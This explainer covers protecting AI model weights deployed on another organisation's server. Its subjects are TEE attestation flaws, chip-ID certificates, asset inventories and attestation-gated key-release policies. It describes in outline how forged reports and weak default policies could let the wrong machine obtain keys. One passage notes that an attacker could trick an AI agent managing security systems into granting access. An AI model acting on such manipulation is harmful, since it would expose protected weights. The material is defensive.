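The chip maker can revoke the certificate for a leaked key, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject its signatures. Someone first has to discover the leak, which is difficult because a forged report signed with the leaked key has a valid signature like any other. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that the machine's owner has to report the problem to the chip maker and may have to wait for the revocation to take effect. An attacker whose key is revoked can also buy another server and extract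 a new key from it.

If firmware can fix a flaw, a verifier can refuse machines below a minimum version. AMD's signed reports include version numbers for this purpose. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an earlier attack that also forged attestation reports by software alone. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum values for the fix. On EPYC 9005 processors, for example, the value must be at least 5, and AMD released the corresponding platform firmware on 26 November 2025.

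A minimum version needs regular revision. Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, so a verifier that enforced only the minimum for Fabricked could still accept a server vulnerable to Mior. Raising the minimum also excludes servers whose honest owners haven't received or installed the update, which can take a long time for reasons a later section covers.

Minimum firmware versions also work only if the chip can prove which version it runs. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from secrets in the chip and its firmware version, so that an outdated machine can't sign as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret for this key on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. An attacker with that secret could presumably produce keys for patched versions too, so raising the minimum wouldn't exclude the machine.

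### Changing the memory encryption

A lasting fix for TEE.fail and DDRop requires different hardware. TEE.fail works because the same data at the same memory address always has the same encrypted form. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors. Sakurai notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted attacks of this kind by varying the encryption on every write. Intel has discontinued that version, partly because of its effect on performance. Chuang and colleagues say that the newer design raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and a large model may well need the extra memory.

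TDX offers a memory mode with stronger integrity checks than its default. DDRop demonstrates reading a virtual machine's memory and switching the machine into debug mode only in the default mode. The Hacker News doesn't place the same limit on the forged launch measurement, so the stronger mode may not prevent it. An integrity check can detect altered data, but old data stored with its old check value can still look valid. To detect this, the processor would also need a protected record of which version is the latest.

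### Proving who holds the machine

Until such hardware is available, the developer can accept evidence only from processors known to be in safe places. Chuang and colleagues recommend lists of approved processors or proof of location. Meta says the protections in its use of SEV-SNP for WhatsApp would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The company did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from a server.

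TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, turns the list of approved processors into a set of certificates. It works in four steps.

1. The organisation that manages a server checks the chip maker's signatures and reads the processor's unique identifier, or chip ID.
2. The organisation signs a certificate containing that chip ID and publishes it.
3. A verifier checks the server's evidence as usual, then compares its chip ID with the one in the organisation's certificate.
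4. If the organisation sells the server, retires it or suspects that someone has compromised it, the organisation revokes the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

The hospital's certificate uses the chip ID because a processor's attestation keys change with each security update. If a competitor extracts a key from its own server and copies the hospital's public certificate, the chip maker's certificate still ties that key to the competitor's chip, whose ID doesn't match the one in the hospital's certificate. On AMD processors, the chip ID is also a field in the report, and someone with an extracted key could write any value there, so the verifier has to check that the chip ID in the report matches the one in AMD's certificate.

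Sakurai's prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each verification on TDX and SGX. It also supports SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent technology, though Sakurai could test the Arm support only in an emulator. The prototype doesn't cover NVIDIA's GPUs, which still need their own list.

Several other methods offer a similar assurance. Sakurai compares them with TEE Anchor, though as its designer he has an interest in the result.

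| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD | Apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel | Works only with Intel's technology |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Depends on the TEE and TPM used | Adds the TPM's weaknesses; a TPM quote takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
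| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Depends on the chip ID | Costly checks, such as witnesses on site, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation managing the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor can also prevent relays. If the server's TLS private key could leak only through a physical attack, a machine in a guarded building would keep its key safe, and the attacker couldn't impersonate it. Sakurai explicitly excludes leaks caused by bugs in the software running inside the TEE. Sardar and colleagues are less optimistic about how keys can leak, and their assumption seems better for AI servers, because the SGLang flaw could have let an attacker run code inside a protected server without touching the hardware. A developer would do better to use TEE Anchor together with attestation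 after the handshake.

### How much trust returns to the operator

An organisation's certificate proves that the organisation signed for the chip, but not that the machine is in a guarded building. The developer has to trust the organisation to sign only for machines it controls, protect its signing key, keep intruders away from the hardware and revoke certificates promptly when machines leave its care.

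This requires less trust than running the model on an ordinary server. If a cloud provider signs, for instance, the customer relies on the provider's guards and procurement staff, but the TEE can still keep the provider's remote administrators from reading the data. The arrangement works best when the people with physical access don't also control the software, since TEE.fail and DDRop require both. It doesn't help against Mior, in which someone who controls the hypervisor and BIOS of a certified server can forge its reports without changing its chip ID.

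If the hospital signs the certificate for its own server, the developer has to rely on the same organisation whose staff it wanted protection from. The certificate can still stop a competitor from using evidence from another machine, but not the hospital, or an employee with the necessary access, from attacking the certified server.

The developer could own the server and sign for it before delivery, which would remove the need to trust the hospital's signing key. But the chip ID stays the same when someone moves the server or attaches a device to its memory, so the developer would still need seals, inspections or some other way to find out what happened to the server after delivery.

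An independent data-centre company could keep the server and sign for it, if the hospital is willing to let its patient records leave the building. Otherwise, inspectors from several organisations, as in the Proof of Cloud Alliance, could check the server at the hospital. The developer would then rely less on the hospital's word, but a visit shows only the machine's condition that day. If the weights are very valuable, the developer may reasonably decide not to send the key to a building it can't inspect.

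## The asset inventory that evidence is checked against

A valid signature on the hospital server's evidence shows that a genuine chip produced it. The developer still has to check the asset inventory to find out whether that chip belongs to the approved server, which other parts the server should contain, which software versions it may run and where it should be.

Google (2019) describes keeping central records of the hardware attributes, assignment and status of its employees' computers, so it can compare the prescribed values with the observed ones and tell whether a device belongs to Google. The US National Security Agency's guidance for defence and national security systems, *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Device Pillar* (2023), likewise calls for both a current and an expected state for every device.

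### A sample record

This invented record is for the hospital's server, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Expected value | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine name | INF-0417 | Certificate issued to the machine at enrolment |
| Chassis serial number | 88K2041 | Manufacturer's certificate, or the label |
| Processor chip IDs | P1, P2 | Chip maker's certificates |
| GPU identifiers | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | NVIDIA's device certificates |
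| TPM endorsement key | 7c1e… | TPM manufacturer's certificate |
| TPM attestation key | 3fa9… | The enrolment check described below |
| Owner | The hospital | Contract |
| Location | Data centre, room 2, rack 14 | Someone who goes to look |
| Firmware | Motherboard 3.2, management controller 1.9, approved GPU version | Signed measurements |
| Software image | 5d0a… | Launch measurement |
| Model | b81f… | Manifest hash in the evidence |
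| Approval date | 2 November 2026 | Signed approval |
| Status | In service | The record's change history |

For processors and GPUs, the record contains permanent identifiers instead of attestation keys, which can change with updates. The verifier follows the certificates from the current key back to the identifier.

The server's evidence can't confirm the owner, location, approval date or status.

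### From purchase to retirement

Most of the fields change at some point, and different people are responsible for the changes.

| Step | Fields that change | Who changes them | What can confirm the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Model, expected parts, owner | Purchasing staff | Order and supplier's parts list |
| Delivery | Serial number, chip IDs, GPU identifiers | Receiving staff | Manufacturer's certificates, compared with the actual parts |
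| Enrolment | TPM keys, machine name, location | Security team | A challenge to the TPM, and a person at the rack |
| Approval | Firmware, image, model, date, status | The developer | Signed reference values and a full attestation |
| Repair | Identifiers of replaced parts, status | Technician proposes, security team approves | Repair order, delivery note and the new part's certificate |
| Update | Firmware, image or model | Whoever approves that software | Publisher's signature, then new evidence |
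| Transfer | Owner, location, machine certificate | Old and new owners | Signed handover and inspection |
| Retirement | Status, keys the verifier accepts | Asset manager | Revocation and erasure records |

Work on the inventory starts before purchase because, as the NSA points out, vendors may sell several variants of the same device, and only some have the necessary components. A buyer who orders by model name could receive a server that can't produce the evidence the developer needs.

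The NSA recommends checking, at delivery, a list of the software's components, a reference integrity manifest and a TPM platform certificate. A platform certificate, issued by the manufacturer, links a particular TPM to the machine it was built into and may also list the machine's parts. Comparing that list with the delivered machine can reveal a part that someone swapped in transit.

To enrol the TPM, the security team first checks the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key. The server then creates an attestation key and sends the public half. The team encrypts a random number so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. If the server returns the right number, the team adds the attestation key to the record. A TPM in another machine could answer the same challenge over the network, so someone should confirm at the rack which machine is responding.

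The organisation can then issue the machine its own certificate. NSA's *Capability 2.1*, which explains how to build an inventory under the US military's zero-trust framework, recommends that this certificate contain the machine's identity, an expiry date and limits on its use. It also recommends multi-factor authentication for certificate requests, because anyone who can enrol a machine can make it look approved.

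The asset inventory has to be updated after repairs. If a technician replaces a failed GPU, the next attestation should fail because the new GPU is not in the inventory. The new GPU's certificate proves only that NVIDIA made it, so the security team needs the repair order and delivery note before adding it. The team should also mark the failed GPU as removed, because it may return to service in someone else's server and would still produce valid reports. Replacing the motherboard usually replaces the TPM too, and the server then has to enrol again.

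The record may have to allow both the old and new versions until an update has reached every machine. Someone then has to remove the old version, or the verifier will keep accepting it.

A retired server can still produce valid evidence because its chips keep their factory keys. So before wiping the server, the hospital should tell the developer to stop accepting its evidence. Wiping the drives isn't enough, since devices can store protected data elsewhere. The NSA recommends also erasing the TPM's memory, resetting the management controller's settings and removing any changes to Secure Boot.

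### Finding machines that nobody recorded

An organisation can keep careful records of every machine it knows about and still have others. Each way of finding them has gaps.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Devices that respond at a network address | Machines that are off or on separate networks, and parts without an address |
| Installed agent | Software, settings and parts visible to the operating system | Machines without the agent, and anything an intruder hides from the operating system |
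| Purchase records | Equipment the organisation bought, connected or not | Borrowed equipment, later repairs and often the current location |
| Cloud interface | Virtual machines in the accounts it can query | Accounts nobody declared, and usually the physical server underneath |

A scan of the hospital's network might find two addresses for the AI server, one for the host and one for the management controller, and list them as separate machines. It wouldn't find the eight GPUs. An agent could list the GPUs, but the verifier would still need their signed reports, because altered software can give the agent false data.

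*Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, shows how large the gaps can be. The office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how six departments searched for banned Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment. Most said their scans covered 76% to 100% of the equipment on their networks. Some of the rest was on classified networks or connected only occasionally.

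In 2019 the Department of Defense also sent staff to inspect cameras and recorders. They found more than 300 devices from the named manufacturers on its main network and more than 1,000 that were not connected to it, which a scan of that network could not have found. Physical searches are slow, however. Only 17 of the department's 46 components took part in this one, although the department estimated that those 17 were responsible for over 75% of the relevant space.

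Cloud systems and zero-trust networks need other methods. *A Zero Trust Approach to AI Asset Inventory* (Dalmet, 2026) argues that scanners work poorly where machines can't freely contact one another and most traffic is encrypted. It suggests querying the systems that grant access instead. For example, identity services can show which programs request keys for AI services, and gateways can show who uses outside models. The article offers no measurements, but the approach makes sense for finding models that staff have set up without telling anyone. It would be less useful for finding a model running offline, which may never request access to anything.

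### Parts lists and measurements

A bill of materials is a supplier's list of what went into a product. A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program or image, with their versions. A hardware bill of materials lists the physical components and their makers. An AI bill of materials may list the model's version, the base model it came from, its training datasets and its adapters.

A measurement identifies what a machine loaded, but it is a hash, so it doesn't show what the loaded files contain. The developer therefore also needs a software bill of materials for each image, which lists the image's components. When researchers disclosed the flaw in SGLang, a developer with these lists could have searched them for the affected version to find every image that contained it, then used the measurements of those images to find the servers running them. This works only if each list includes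 the hash of the image it describes, because otherwise the list might describe a different build.

A supplier's list can also be wrong or incomplete. Officials told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to share details of their supply chains. The Treasury discovered that a US company and a banned manufacturer had colluded to sell it rebranded surveillance equipment. Attestation would help only with parts that can identify themselves and sign a report, so it can't reveal who made a server's power supply.

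NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes a "Reference Deployment Bill of Materials" that covers the server and GPUs, firmware and host software, the virtual machine, the key-release service, the encrypted model, the network and the tests. It also assigns responsibility for each area. For example, the model provider and software vendor keep the record of the encrypted model, while the equipment maker and platform operator record the firmware. The tests use a non-sensitive sample key and model, and include cases that should fail. These cases are useful because a verifier that accepts everything would pass any test that used only good machines.

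The checklist includes server models and counts, and the GPUs' type, form factor and number. It doesn't explicitly list individual GPU identifiers, or the server's location or approval status. A developer who recorded only the listed items could confirm that the hospital's server had eight GPUs of the right type, but couldn't detect GPU X in place of GPU H. The checklist describes how to set up a deployment, and the developer has to add the missing fields to use it as an asset inventory.

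### What US guidance requires or recommends

The NSA describes four levels of maturity for an inventory. At the first, staff compile a largely manual list, perhaps from several partial ones. At the highest, the inventory covers every device and updates in real time, and the network blocks any device not on it. The guidance doesn't set a scanning interval in days. *Capability 2.1* similarly requires devices to enrol before they connect, and recommends checking existing documents and physical equipment as well as using automated tools. The NSA calls its implementation steps "not prescriptive or mandatory".

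CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022) is compulsory for US civilian agencies. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave them until 3 April 2023 to meet these intervals:

- Agencies must run automated asset discovery every 7 days, covering at least all the IPv4 addresses they use. IPv4 is the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems.
- They must start a check for vulnerabilities on every discovered asset every 14 days, even if the previous check hasn't finished.
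- They must begin sending the results to a central dashboard within 72 hours of completing discovery.
- When CISA asks for a special search, they must be able to start it within 72 hours and provide the available results within 7 days of the request.

The directive would apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private one. It covers assets with an IP address, including virtual machines, and excludes short-lived assets such as containers. A GPU normally has no IP address, so an agency could meet the discovery requirement with an inventory that lists an AI server but none of its GPUs. The inventory could also omit model-serving software that runs in a container.

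The directive appears to still be in force. GAO described its 7-day and 14-day intervals as current requirements in May 2026. In June, CISA (2026) reworked two earlier directives on fixing vulnerabilities, neither of them 23-01. An industry coalition wants a further directive for the systems that control buildings and machinery. Starks (2026) reports in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that the coalition says CISA still lacks a full view of the assets that agencies manage.

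NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 that applies general cybersecurity guidance to AI. The draft proposes inventories that include models, keys, agents, data, and the connections and permissions between them, but it does not specify how often to scan.

The draft is less helpful on hardware. On a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 3, it rates hardware inventories a 3 for securing AI systems and says that standard practices apply. Its specific advice to list AI processors appears only in its guidance on using AI for cyber defence. A developer protecting weights on someone else's server should treat the list of GPUs as more urgent than a 3, because the verifier needs it to decide where the weights may go.

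The profile was still a draft in November 2026, when NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The page now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

### How evidence and inventory correct each other

Attestation can expose errors in the inventory. If the record lists motherboard firmware 3.2 and the server reports 3.3, somebody may have installed an update without recording it. If the record lists GPU H and the server reports GPU J, somebody may have made a repair without recording it. An attack could also cause either mismatch, so someone has to investigate before changing the record.

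The inventory can also expose problems that attestation alone would miss. A stolen or retired server can still send valid evidence, which should be rejected because of the server's status in the inventory. Two virtual machines may both report GPU A, although the inventory assigns it to only one server. If only 39 of the 40 servers listed as in service send evidence, the inventory shows which one someone needs to find.

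### When the record copies the evidence

Large organisations can't update every record by hand. BeyondCorp, Google's access system for employees, has an inventory service that continuously collects and publishes changes in the state of known devices (*BeyondCorp*, 2016). Automating the inventory is dangerous when its expected values come from the same evidence that the verifier will later check against them.

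In the earlier toy example of measured boot, the approved kernel leaves the register at 35 and the altered one leaves it at 42. Suppose a program copies the latest measurement into the inventory every night to stop false alarms after updates.

| Day | Kernel running | Value in the evidence | Expected value in the inventory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Approved | 35 | 35 | Pass |
| Tuesday | Altered | 42 | 35 | Fail |
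| Wednesday | Altered | 42 | 42 | Pass |

The attack causes one alarm on Tuesday, which staff might attribute to a routine update. If the program copies the new value before Tuesday's check, the attack causes no alarm.

The same mistake can admit the wrong machine. If a competitor's server sends valid evidence, a discovery tool adds it to the inventory for that reason, without anyone checking who owns it. The verifier then accepts the server because it is in the inventory.

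The simplest protection is to store observed and expected values separately. Software can update the observed values freely, and a newly discovered machine can go into the inventory marked as unapproved. An expected value should change only based on information from a source that the machine being checked can't influence.

The right source depends on the field. New firmware values can come from a manifest signed by the manufacturer, and software can import them automatically after checking the signature. According to Google Cloud's documentation, for example, its verification service collects endorsements directly from hardware vendors, though Google maintains its own reference values. Values for the image and model come from the developer's signed manifest. A manufacturer's manifest can't establish that GPU J belongs in the hospital's server, so that change needs a repair order or an inspection.

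A server's first inventory entry also needs an independent source, because values measured from the server on arrival would reflect any malicious firmware already on it.

In the hospital's case, the developer should keep its own copy of the record so that the hospital's employees can't edit the expected values. The hospital would propose changes, and the developer would accept or reject them. But the repair order for GPU J also comes from the hospital, and a dishonest employee could forge it. The developer could confirm directly with the supplier that it shipped J to the hospital, but only an inspection or trustworthy evidence from the server could show where J was installed.

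## Access rules that depend on the verified state of a machine

The developer now has the server's evidence and its own record of what that evidence should contain. It still needs a rule for turning a comparison of the two into a decision about the key. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) describes a general way to organise such decisions. Under zero trust, an organisation judges each request for access on the requester's verified identity and state, never on network location alone.

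NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone who gets through security can mix freely in the boarding area. Similarly, a machine inside the firewall of a traditional company network can reach much of the rest of the network. If the hospital kept the model's key on such a network, any compromised machine in the building could request it. NIST recommends moving the check close to the resource, so that the trusted area behind it is small. For model weights, that area can be a single confidential virtual machine.

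### The parts of an access decision

NIST divides access control among three components. The policy engine decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access, and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by creating any credentials the session needs and issuing the command to open or close the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and allows or blocks traffic. One program can do several of these jobs.

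The policy engine needs information from other systems, such as the asset inventory, reports of new attacks and the requirements for each resource. NIST recommends that the people responsible for the data and those responsible for the work that uses it both help write those requirements.

The hospital's server needs two enforcement points because the developer and the hospital each have something to protect. The developer's key service withholds the key to the weights until the server passes the developer's check. The hospital can put a gateway in front of the server that forwards patient records only after the server passes the hospital's own check. They may reach different decisions about the same server. For example, the developer may accept serving software that logs every prompt, but the hospital probably would not.

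### From request to decryption

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside TEEs under Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a 2026 reference architecture based on it. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and pods on one machine normally share the host's kernel. In this architecture, each pod instead runs in its own small confidential virtual machine.

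The checking is done by Trustee, which NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes as three cooperating services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases keys, the Attestation Service checks evidence, and a third service stores the reference values. If the developer runs Trustee on its own computers, a request for the hospital's key goes like this:

1. An agent inside the virtual machine contacts the key broker and sends it evidence from the processor and the GPUs.
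2. The broker passes the evidence to the Attestation Service, which compares it with the reference values. This service can ask NVIDIA or Intel to judge the evidence from their own hardware.
3. The developer's software looks up the processor and GPUs in the asset inventory.
4. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token containing the result, and the agent uses the token to request a particular key.
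5. The broker applies its policy for that key. If the policy allows the release, the broker fetches the key from storage and sends it to the virtual machine over a protected channel.
6. The model's container receives the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

In NIST's terms, Trustee's policies act as the policy engine, and the broker is both administrator and enforcement point.

NVIDIA's published workflow doesn't include the inventory lookup in step 3, so the developer has to add it, for example by giving the policy a list of approved chip IDs. Confidential Containers' *Policies* suggests another way to identify virtual machines, using "init-data", a block of settings that the host supplies when the virtual machine starts. The settings can contain an identifier for each virtual machine, and the evidence includes a hash of the block. But a competitor's host could supply the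 same identifier, so the developer still needs the chip ID to identify the hardware.

The policy should also check the init-data, which contains the agent policy that limits what the host can ask the virtual machine to do. In this design, the virtual machine downloads its containers after it starts, so the launch measurement alone doesn't identify them. If the developer didn't check the init-data, the hospital's administrator could supply a looser agent policy and might then get the virtual machine to run another program.

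Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a related problem in *C8s*, the company's own system, which protects a whole Kubernetes machine at once. Every pod on a machine has the same launch measurement, so a rule based only on that measurement would let any pod fetch another pod's key. The company therefore gives each workload an identity based on the code it runs. The company says a pod that runs the right image with different start-up options can get the encrypted weights but not the key.

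Ordinary Kubernetes also gives pods identities, but its central management software assigns them. An administrator who controls that software could give the model's identity to a program that copies the weights.

### What NVIDIA leaves outside the protection

NVIDIA says the Confidential Containers design doesn't protect against flaws in the application, and that applications have to secure their own network connections and storage. The operator can also shut down a workload or refuse to start it. For the version of the architecture that uses ordinary confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also doesn't cover a malicious image from the model's provider or an application that logs users' data.

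Those last two exclusions matter more to the hospital than to the developer. Attestation can prove that the server runs the developer's image, but that image could write patient records to a log and send the log elsewhere. NVIDIA gives the data's owner control over outgoing connections, logging and retention. It also says that code handling customers' data may need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds. The hospital should probably block all outgoing connections except those the server needs, to limit the damage even if a reviewer misses something.

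### A rule for releasing the key

The developer's rule could look like this:

```
release the key only if
    the inventory assigns this processor and these GPUs
        to one machine, and that machine is in service
    and the processor's evidence is valid
    and every GPU's evidence is valid
    and all firmware is at or above its minimum version
    and the software image and init-data are approved
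    and the nonce is unused and less than 5 minutes old
otherwise
    refuse, and log the reason
```

"Valid" here means that the signatures and certificates are good, nobody has revoked them, and the hardware is in full confidential mode with debugging off. The five-minute limit is only an example, but any limit has to leave enough time for slow verification services, including any that check the GPUs.

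The table applies the rule to the hospital's server, to a competitor's server of the same model running the same image, and to an older server that the hospital owns and has listed.

| Condition | Hospital's AI server | Competitor's server | Hospital's older server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed and in service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Processor evidence valid | Yes | Yes | No, it has no TEE |
| GPU evidence valid | Yes | Yes | No |
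| Firmware at or above minimum | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Image and init-data approved | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Nonce recent | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Decision | Release | Refuse | Refuse |

The rule should refuse the older server even if it has a TPM that can sign a fresh report of its boot software, because the hospital's administrator could read the weights from the server's memory. A later section covers the restricted access such a machine might get.

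The developer's rule is what NIST calls criteria-based, meaning the requester has to meet every condition. A score-based rule adds up weighted points and grants access above a threshold. If all six conditions had equal weight, the competitor's server would score 5 out of 6, or 83%, and would get the key if the threshold were 80%. A criteria-based rule is better here because meeting the other conditions can't make up for failing one.

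NIST also prefers rules that take past behaviour into account. Its example is an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The key broker could likewise raise an alert if a server requested its key ten times in one night, rather than after monthly maintenance as it normally does, even if every request met the conditions.

### Default policies and tests

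Trustee's default policy is much weaker than the developer's rule. According to Confidential Containers, it allows any request whose evidence comes from a real TEE, but guarantees nothing about the software inside. The competitor's server would get the key even if it ran an image altered to copy the weights.

A stricter built-in policy, called "affirming", requires the Attestation Service to approve the software too. It would refuse the altered image but accept the competitor's server running the approved image. The project's sample version checks only the processor's result, so a developer who copies it has to add a check for the GPUs.

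Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, part of the manual for the company's version of Trustee, describes an even weaker setting, a "permissive" profile for development and testing that allows all requests.

A developer could easily fail to notice that a policy is too weak. NVIDIA's trial installation of Trustee ends with a request from a machine without a TEE, and a refusal counts as success. The default policy passes that test. The developer should also send requests from an unlisted machine with a TEE and from a listed machine running an altered image, because the default policy would wrongly accept both.

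### The gap between the check and the use

NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so a server may run for months after a single check. NIST recommends evaluating a machine throughout its session, with new checks after a set time, a request for a new resource or suspicious activity.

Attesting the same virtual machine again produces the same launch measurement, because that measurement can't change after launch. A second check is still useful because the developer may since have raised the minimum firmware version or withdrawn an image with a known flaw, the chip maker may have revoked a certificate, or a technician may have replaced a GPU. Even frequent checks won't necessarily reveal an attacker who has taken over the serving software in memory.

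Suppose a server passes attestation at 10:00 and receives a credential for downloading model updates. At 10:05, the developer learns of a serious firmware flaw and raises the minimum firmware version. The developer has three main ways to limit how long an old attestation result remains useful.

| Method | When the server loses access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that lasts 60 minutes | 11:00 | The server keeps access until then |
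| New attestation every 15 minutes | 10:15 | Each check depends on the verifier |
| Revocation | When the enforcement point receives the notice | The notice may arrive late or never |

A short-lived credential is the most dependable of these because it expires even if nobody can reach the server. But renewal must require the server to pass attestation again, or the server could keep its access without another check. The credential's lifetime also adds to the age of the evidence. If the developer accepts evidence up to 5 minutes old and issues a credential for 60 minutes, the server could still be using the credential 65 minutes after it produced the evidence.

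Revocation is the fastest way to cut off access when it works, but an attacker who controls the network may be able to block the revocation notice. It seems best to combine it with short-lived credentials, which limit the harm if the notice doesn't arrive.

### Weights already in memory

The decryption key doesn't expire, so a server that has kept a copy can use it again on the same encrypted file, whatever happens to its other credentials. The developer can limit the loss by encrypting each new version of the model with a new key and withholding it from servers that have failed a check.

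These rules do not remove weights that are already in memory. The approved software could include a kind of lease, erasing the weights and stopping unless the developer regularly renews its permission. A lease can shut down an outdated server whose software still works as intended, but an attacker who controls the software can disable the lease.

The host can also interfere with a lease based on time, because many TEEs have no clock of their own. The software could count requests instead, for example by answering at most 10,000 before the lease must be renewed. This would limit how much anyone could use the model, but an attacker who had found a way to read protected memory could still copy the weights.

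The hospital can also act more directly by cutting the server's network connection, which makes it harder for an attacker to send the weights elsewhere, or by turning the server off, which clears its memory but may destroy traces that investigators need. It should cut the connection immediately if someone may be stealing the weights, but if the only problem is outdated firmware, it can let the server finish its current requests and then update it.

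The developer can't do either of these things itself. It can require them in its contract, but that won't help much if the attacker is the administrator who would have to do them.

### When the verifier is down

If a server needs the verifier to get its key, a verifier outage can stop the model from starting. NIST warns that a cloud provider's mistake could make the policy engine unreachable and stop a whole organisation from working. An attacker could also flood the policy engine with traffic or block messages from one office.

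The developer should still refuse to release keys during a verifier outage. If the developer released them whenever the verifier failed to answer, the hospital's administrator could get the key by blocking the server's messages to the verifier. A backup verifier should apply the same rule as the main one, since an attacker could otherwise shut down the main one to force a switch to weaker checks.

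A server that has already passed attestation has the weights in memory, so stopping it during a brief outage would harm patients' care without taking back anything the server holds. The developer could let it continue for a fixed period, such as 24 hours, but give it no new keys. The remaining danger is that the server restarts during the outage and needs its key again. NIST recommends running the policy service in several places, and the hospital could keep a second server running with the model loaded.

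Some sites have no outside connection even in normal operation. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, a report on a discussion among US federal officials, says many government missions run in disconnected or classified environments where they can't rely on external services. Such a site needs a local verifier, and somebody has to bring it new reference values and revocation lists. If staff update the revocation list monthly, the verifier could keep accepting a certificate for nearly a month after it is revoked. The site therefore has to set a maximum age for the list.

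### Who may grant an exception

Sometimes a server that nobody has tampered with will fail the rule. For example, the developer may raise the minimum firmware version before the server's manufacturer has released the update. The hospital would then want an exception, but it shouldn't be able to grant one for the developer's weights.

NVIDIA's division of responsibilities suggests who should approve exceptions to the key rule. The model's provider sets the conditions for releasing the key, and the data's owner accepts the risks to its data. The platform operator is responsible for keeping the service available and has no access to the model's keys. This division is sensible because the operator is usually under the most pressure to get a failed server running again. An exception should therefore need the developer's approval, and the hospital should approve separately if the exception puts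 patient records at greater risk.

An exception should also be narrow. For example, the developer could allow INF-0417 to run motherboard firmware 3.1 instead of 3.2 until 15 December, while still enforcing every other condition. The developer shouldn't waive the requirement for valid processor evidence, because without it the developer can't confirm what software and firmware the server is running. If a legitimate machine is missing from the inventory, the developer should enrol it properly.

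### Controlling the people who control the rule

Someone who can edit the release policy can get the key it protects without attacking the hospital's server. Confidential Containers' instructions show that anyone with an administrator's private key can replace the policy with one command, and that one of the ready-made policies allows every request. The administrator could switch to that policy, let the competitor's server fetch the protected key, and then restore the original policy.

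NIST recommends logging and auditing every change to the policy engine's configuration. The log should be stored where the administrator can't edit it, and the developer could require two people to approve each change. Under NVIDIA's plan, the organisation that releases keys has no control over the host or its virtual machines by default. This makes it harder for one person to both weaken the access rule and run the machine that gains access as a result.

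The key broker needs protection as well. Confidential AI runs its broker inside a confidential virtual machine, which should keep the host's administrators from reading the keys, but someone with the policy administrator's key could still install a bad policy. To detect this, the developer would need a hash of the current policy in the broker's own evidence, or some other independent record of the policy.

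Cisco likewise says that an organisation using its access-control product has to secure the system that makes the decisions, including its administrative access, logs and clock. The clock is easy to overlook, but an attacker who set it back could make old evidence look recent or bring an expired exception back into force.

Some organisations also let AI agents manage their security systems. NIST warns that an agent may need only an API key (a kind of password for programs) where a human administrator would need several forms of proof of identity. An attacker who can interact with the agent may trick it into granting access. A cautious developer could let an agent revoke access by itself, but require a person to approve any change that makes an access rule less strict. Wrongful revocations would still cause outages, but they wouldn't expose the model's weights.

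### Comply-to-connect and Microsoft's guidance

The US Defense Department applies similar rules to its networks under its comply-to-connect programme. The department's chief information officer requires a policy under which every device must be authorised, authenticated and compliant before it connects. A related policy denies access by default, so the network blocks any device that the department doesn't manage, whether on site or remote.

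In an example from NSA, a contractor tries to connect a personal device, and the network blocks it and alerts the security team. Another device with an expired certificate stays in quarantine until someone renews the certificate. Comply-to-connect also requires automatic repair of devices that fall out of compliance, according to Cisco, which sells products for the programme.

The checks continue after a device connects. cyber.trackr.live's *DoD Compliance · STIG*, a copy of the Defense Department's security settings for Cisco's product, requires the product to track devices on the network continuously, send an alert if it can't reach the central event log, and store traffic records locally if an outage interrupts logging.

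According to DoD CIO, Department of Defense devices that can't join the central identity system must either get an exception based on a risk analysis or go on a list for retirement. A similar rule applies to applications that can't work behind an access gateway. NSA (2026) published guidelines in January for carrying out 77 of the department's zero-trust activities.

Passing comply-to-connect shouldn't be enough to get a model's key. NSA's *Device Pillar* recommends checking a device's software versions and encryption settings, and looking for signs of compromise, at every access request. It names TPMs as one of the tools. A server could pass these checks without having a TEE. Conversely, a confidential virtual machine could meet the developer's rule while the host beneath it lacks security updates, because the rule deliberately doesn't rely on the host's operating system. A military AI server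 would therefore need to pass both the comply-to-connect checks and the developer's.

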